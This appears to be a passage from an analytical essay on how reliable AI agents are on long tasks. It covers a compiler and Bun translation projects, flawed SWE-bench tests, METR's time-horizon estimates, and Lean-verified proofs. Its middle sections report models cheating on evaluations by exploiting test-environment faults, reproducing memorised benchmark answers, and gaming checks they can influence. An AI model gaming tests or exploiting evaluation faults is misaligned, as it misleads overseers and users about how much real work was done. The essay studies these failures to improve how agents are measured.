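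The compiler passes 99% of most test suites, but it isn't a substitute for GCC. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program, still had bugs. One component for starting Linux on x86 processors was over 60 kilobytes, above the limit of 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits, but new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

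### Why these projects outlast the compounding formula

Suppose each of Bun's 1,448 files took 20 steps to translate, with a 1% chance of error at each step. If a single error failed the project, its chance of success would be about one in 10^126. But 82% of the files would be right on the first attempt. If a check caught every wrong file and an agent translated it again until it was right, the project would always finish, with an average of about 1.2 attempts per file. A longer project would then take more work but would be no more likely to fail.

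Real checks let some errors through. If the check accepts 1% of wrong files and all the right ones, about 0.22% of accepted files are wrong, or three in the whole project. Under the strict rule that one error means failure, the project still fails 96% of the time. Software teams rarely apply that rule, because they can repair most faults after release. If the faults are independent, tolerating ten of them makes a large difference:

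| Faults the project can tolerate | 99% horizon (files) | 50% horizon (files) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 311 |
| Ten | about 2,150 | about 4,800 |

Tolerating faults lengthens the 50% horizon about fifteenfold and the 99% horizon nearly five-hundredfold, so it helps most where high reliability matters. Success still falls quickly beyond the 50% horizon, since a project ten times the size of Bun would have about 32 faults. The calculation does not apply to a fault that destroys data the first time it appears, and a mistake in the translation guide could put the same fault in hundreds of files at once.

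The tests also replace some of the model's memory. In the MD5 experiment, gpt-oss-120b had to keep track of which round it had reached, and sometimes lost its place. An agent that joins the compiler project on the tenth day can run the tests on the current code to see what remains to be done, rather than rely on progress notes, which can be wrong or out of date. Sumner similarly used the compiler's 16,000 error messages as a list of work to divide among the agents.

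This works as long as repairs don't create too many new faults. Let ρ be the average number of new failures that each repair causes. Clearing a list of B failures then takes

B(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = B/(1 − ρ)

repairs, provided ρ is below 1. A list of 1,000 failures needs about 2,000 repairs at ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 at ρ = 0.9. If ρ reaches 1, the list stops shrinking. As a program grows, a change can break more things, so ρ probably rises. This would explain why the compiler stalled after two weeks of progress instead of failing at some particular step. An automatic check that blocks harmful changes lowers ρ, but only for behaviour that the tests cover.

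Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours. This isn't comparable to the time horizons METR has measured, which are all far shorter, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much of the Bun project consisted of files that agents could translate separately. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. The Linux kernel was like that, and the agents got stuck on it until Carlini found a way to divide it.

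Nobody can work out a success rate from these two projects, because engineers seldom publish accounts of attempts they abandon. Carlini does report that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler and that Opus 4.5 could not produce one that compiled large real projects. Both authors also work for the company that sells the model. Both chose jobs with unusually good checks, since a translation has its original to match, and C has public test suites and a mature compiler to compare against. Most long projects lack such checks. The human interventions also matter. Without them, the Bun translation might well have failed within minutes, when the agents started undoing one another's work.

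### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified shows how poorly tests written for one purpose can work for another. Each of its 500 problems comes from a repair to an open-source Python project, and a model succeeds if its version passes the tests that came with that repair. The model sees the description of the problem but not the tests. Three experts reviewed every problem before it entered the set.

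OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention, so a working repair that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, the original repair had fixed three issues, but the description covered only one.

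The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Broken tests are one reason a model might fail that way. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Choosing problems this way also made the audit unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those.

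Every model OpenAI probed must have seen some of the problems in training, because it could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from notes on a later release.

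OpenAI therefore recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review, with five engineers checking each task, found 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so both counts may be low. This time the auditors also found tests that were too lenient. This was the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and for 4.1% according to the review with agents.

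The best models score 80.3% on these tasks. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark, even if it passed every sound one. Lenient tests can account for at most about two thirds of those passes. The rest must be on tasks with some other main flaw, where the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Using the lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is 7.7% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied existing solutions.

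A flawed test does more damage than an average rate suggests, because it rejects the same correct work every time. The true acceptance rate on such a task is zero, so anything that passes is wrong, however good the model is. For example, if one of the shop's tests still checks for the old tax on foreign orders, an agent that repairs the checkout correctly will fail it on every attempt. A harness that keeps going until every test passes can then accept only work that restores the wrong tax or gets around the test.

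### Three horizons for one model

An agent can also pass a sound test without doing the task. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on its usual suite and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. The estimate of the model's 50% horizon depends on what happens to these runs:

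| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and excluding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of three and a half months, that gap equals about 16 months of progress.

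A small example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose an agent attempts sixteen-hour tasks and solves 30% honestly, cheats on 40% and fails 30%. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if those runs are left out, since the agent solves half of the remaining tasks. The 50% horizon is therefore below, above or exactly sixteen hours, respectively. Leaving the runs out assumes that, without cheating, the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

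The success rate the agent could have achieved without cheating lies somewhere between the first rate and the second, but nobody knows exactly where, because nobody knows how the cheating runs would otherwise have ended. For someone who needs the work done, a cheating run is a failure, so METR's usual rule of counting it as one is right. Even the rate under that rule may be too high, since it counts any cheating the reviewers missed as success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the publication of these results, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

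### Gains measured by a check that the agent can influence

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol cast doubt on any reliability gain when the only evidence for it is that more work passes a check the agent can game. For example, if an agent gets 10% of its steps wrong and a test catches every error, the measured error rate is 10%. If the agent then finds ways to get 90% of its wrong steps past the test, the measured rate drops to 1%. The measured 50% horizon rises from about 7 steps to about 69, but the agent does no more correct work than before.

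Exploits can also make the curve appear to change shape. Suppose an agent with a 1% error rate per step can pass one task in five by cheating, whatever the task's length. At 690 steps, it succeeds without cheating about once in a thousand attempts, but its measured success rate is about 20% and stays near 20% for longer tasks. Fitting a Weibull curve to these results would give a κ below 1, as if the hazard fell during long tasks. Success on very long tasks is therefore convincing only if someone has examined how the longest runs succeeded.

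Retries make this worse on hard tasks, as they do with other false acceptances. Training that rewards a model for passing tests could favour exploits in the same way.

The checks in the Bun project were harder for the agents to influence. People had written the tests years before for a different version of the program, the agents deleted or skipped none of them, and Sumner made sure they had run. When the agents used empty functions to satisfy the compiler, the reviewers could compare them with the old code, and the test suite would have exposed many of the gaps. GCC served as a similar outside standard for the compiler project. But a model that can edit the tests, or that writes both the code and its tests, has no such standard.

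Another safeguard is to have people judge the finished work. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole than when software scores it. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

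Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically scored benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. The comparison doesn't show whether the scoring or the tasks caused the difference, since a company's research is also less well defined than a benchmark problem. Such research often has no test suite, and someone has to decide what a correct result would be before a program can check for it.

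## Mathematical proofs checked by machine

Bun's tests missed some faults in the translation because a test suite covers only some of the cases that can arise. A mathematical proof covers every case, and software called a proof assistant can check it. The proof assistant reads definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

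AI provers mostly use Lean, which has a large shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. A small part of Lean, the kernel, makes the final check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* stresses that the kernel applies fixed logical rules, whereas a language model works statistically. The kernel's false acceptance rate f is therefore close to zero. But it rejects many correct arguments, because a proof that skips a detail fails until somebody fills the gap.

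### A small proof, round by round

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a theorem short enough to follow in full. If p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 for every real number x ≥ −1. They also give a wrong proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². A model that started from this mistake might go through four rounds with Lean:

1. The model proposes to replace p(x) with (x − 1)(x + 1)². That product expands to x³ + x² − x − 1, so Lean can't confirm that the two expressions are equal and returns an error.
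2. The model proposes (x − 1)²(x + 1) instead. Lean accepts this and returns the remaining goal, (x − 1)²(x + 1) ≥ 0.
3. The model proposes to show that each factor is at least zero. Lean replaces the goal with two smaller ones, (x − 1)² ≥ 0 and x + 1 ≥ 0.
4. The model proves the first with a library theorem about squares and the second from the assumption x ≥ −1. No goals remain, and the kernel checks the finished proof.

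Each proposal and Lean's reply make up one step. The wrong factorisation costs a round, but no later step can build on it.

A model can also write the whole proof before Lean checks any of it. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the model is asked for a complete proof each time. Each new prompt contains its previous reasoning and code, along with feedback from Lean or a reviewing agent.

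*Aristotle* (2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic that combines a search over proof steps with planning in ordinary language. A model first writes an informal proof, then breaks it into lemmas, which are intermediate results with their own short proofs. It translates the lemmas into Lean and corrects them when Lean reports errors. The search tries to prove the lemmas first and then the target theorem.

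The paper calls this process noisy. The informal proof usually has gaps, and some lemmas are still misstated after correction. These errors waste effort but don't endanger the result, because Lean won't accept a proof of a false lemma, and a true lemma that differs from the intended one may or may not help the proof. Only the target theorem has to be stated exactly as intended.

The AI system Aristotle reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). A year earlier, Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a companion geometry system had reached silver-medal standard by together solving four of six problems. Two newer Lean agents have each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students.

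Research papers are harder to formalize. *LeanMarathon* (2026) tested a system built for long formalizations on two papers about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system completed both, while Aristotle failed on both after tens of hours. The comparison comes from LeanMarathon's own developers. Aristotle's failure still shows the benefit of a sound checker, because the user got no proof rather than a wrong one.

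### What length costs when the checker is sound

If f is zero, the residual-error formula gives an error rate of zero among accepted steps, however often the model is wrong, as long as it sometimes produces a step that passes. A run then ends with either an accepted proof or no proof. Longer proofs need more attempts, but they are no more likely to be wrong once Lean has accepted them.

How many more attempts the agent needs depends on whether it can work on one piece at a time. Large Lean projects use a blueprint, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of a proof's statements and how they depend on one another. LeanMarathon's blueprint for one of the two papers has 111 pieces to prove and 8,513 lines of Lean, or about 77 lines per piece.

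Suppose each attempt at a piece succeeds one time in five. The third column of the table assumes a checker that only accepts or rejects a complete proof, without locating the error. The last column adds the assumption that one piece in a hundred is beyond the model, however often it tries.

| Pieces in the proof | Average attempts, checking each piece | Average attempts, checking only the whole | Chance that every piece is within reach |
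|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 50 | 9.8 million | 90% |
| 111 | 555 | about 4 × 10^77 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | about 10^699 | 0.004% |

Checking each piece makes the work grow in proportion to length. The last column still falls exponentially, so a sound checker doesn't guarantee that a long run will finish. An agent can sometimes get past an impossible piece by dividing the proof differently, so the real decline is slower. The accepted pieces remain valid, and a stronger model or a person can take over where the agent stopped.

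A checker also can't determine which true statements are worth proving. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports a 20-hour run in which an agent called Pharos collected 273 verified facts while working toward a theorem, but only four were used in the final proof. Pharos uses a language model to verify facts, but an agent using Lean can waste effort in the same way.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with Claude and is about 17.4 million lines of Lean. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake and nobody could check them, the chance that the whole proof was sound would be about 1 in 35 million. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann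 Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

Checking the proof took far less time than finding it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that two independently written checkers then accepted the exported proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3. Alpöge steered the search, so Claude was not working alone for those six weeks.

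### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model that had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Many results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. In August, OpenAI had released ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

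The warning proved justified within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two borrowed from it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error. Formalizing the first argument in Lean would have exposed the wrong sign and kept the faulty construction out of the other two papers.

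By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

People can't quickly check the proofs that a machine hasn't checked. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found that only seven were relevant and only one had a Lean proof.

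Language models can read the manuscripts faster, but they accept incorrect proofs much more often than Lean does. In a system called OSVerify, one model proposes errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. Liu reports that OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after revision. Liu helped develop OSVerify, so independent tests would be welcome.

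OSVerify rejected 58% of the wrong proofs in a test on research-level problems, which used a deliberately weak model and allowed at most 5% of correct proofs to be rejected. It passed the other 42%, so its approval multiplied the odds that a proof was right by only about 2.3. Stronger models can also miss the same error. In twelve rounds of checks, Claude and GPT models found nothing wrong in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the proof.

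### What Lean can accept by mistake

A formal statement may differ from what its author meant. In 2025, a post announcing *MENTA v6* presented a Lean file as a full formalization of a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, with no missing proofs. A reader pointed to a line marked in a comment as a stub of the zeta function, the function that the hypothesis is about. If a placeholder replaces that function, even a valid proof about the placeholder establishes nothing about prime numbers.

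Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because others had already written the formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding this statement to Mathlib, and the verifiers confirmed that Alpöge had proved the same one. The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) similarly counts a problem as solved only if a program called Comparator accepts the proof. Comparator checks the submitted theorem against the official statement, so an agent can't pass by proving something easier.

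Even when the formal theorem is right, the written paper can differ from it. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate their wrong proof about p(x) into Lean, and it repaired the factorisation and returned a correct proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time if an external force acts on the fluid. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the corresponding Lean result needs five, so it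 is weaker. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes its theorem. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger lemma, since Lean has never checked it.

A proof can also depend on something nobody has proved. Lean lets an author write "sorry" where a proof is missing, which is useful in a draft, or add a new axiom. An agent that added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so this is easy to detect. ENTER.CO reports that Sutherland's checks of Alpöge's main theorems found only Lean's three standard axioms.

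Lean has had bugs, and a bug that let someone prove a contradiction would let them prove any statement. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute and Hernández (2025) considered deliberate attempts to trick the system, and Hernández distinguished a proof that exploits a bug from a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Preventing the exploit requires a better checker, but even a perfect checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

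Even rare checker faults matter in long automated searches. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad attempt in ten million, a model that makes a million attempts to prove a false statement has about a 10% chance of getting a false proof accepted. Using separately written checkers reduces this risk because they are unlikely to share a bug. Mint reports that two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The verifiers also ran the checkers on an exported copy containing only data, which kept any malicious code in the original files away from them.

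### Goals that are hard to state formally

A machine-checked proof is most valuable when its statement is short and people already agree on what it means. Readers can trust Alpöge's result without reading 17.4 million lines, as long as someone has read the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib. Even within mathematics, many problems lack such a definition. *FrontierMath Erdős* includes only conjectures that its developers can state with Mathlib's definitions or a few short additions.

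Some software has specifications of this kind. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, reports that Microsoft has used Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in production code. An encryption algorithm has an exact mathematical description, and a proof can show that a program follows it for every possible input. The Bun translation would be much harder to verify this way, because a specification of everything the old program did might be nearly as long as the program.

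Mathematicians also want results to be new and proofs to give insight, which Lean doesn't check. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, and Aristotle formalized the proofs. Liu notes that one of the problems, number 397, had already appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. ENTER.CO quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who considers Alpöge's proof extremely likely to be correct but says that no human understands it yet.

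In the checkout repair, a programmer could write the tax rule in Lean and have an agent prove that the code follows it for every order, not just those in the test suite. That would rule out a forgotten file or a wrong rate for one country. But if the agent writes the rule itself and again misreads the law on gift orders, Lean will accept the proof and the shop will still charge the wrong tax.
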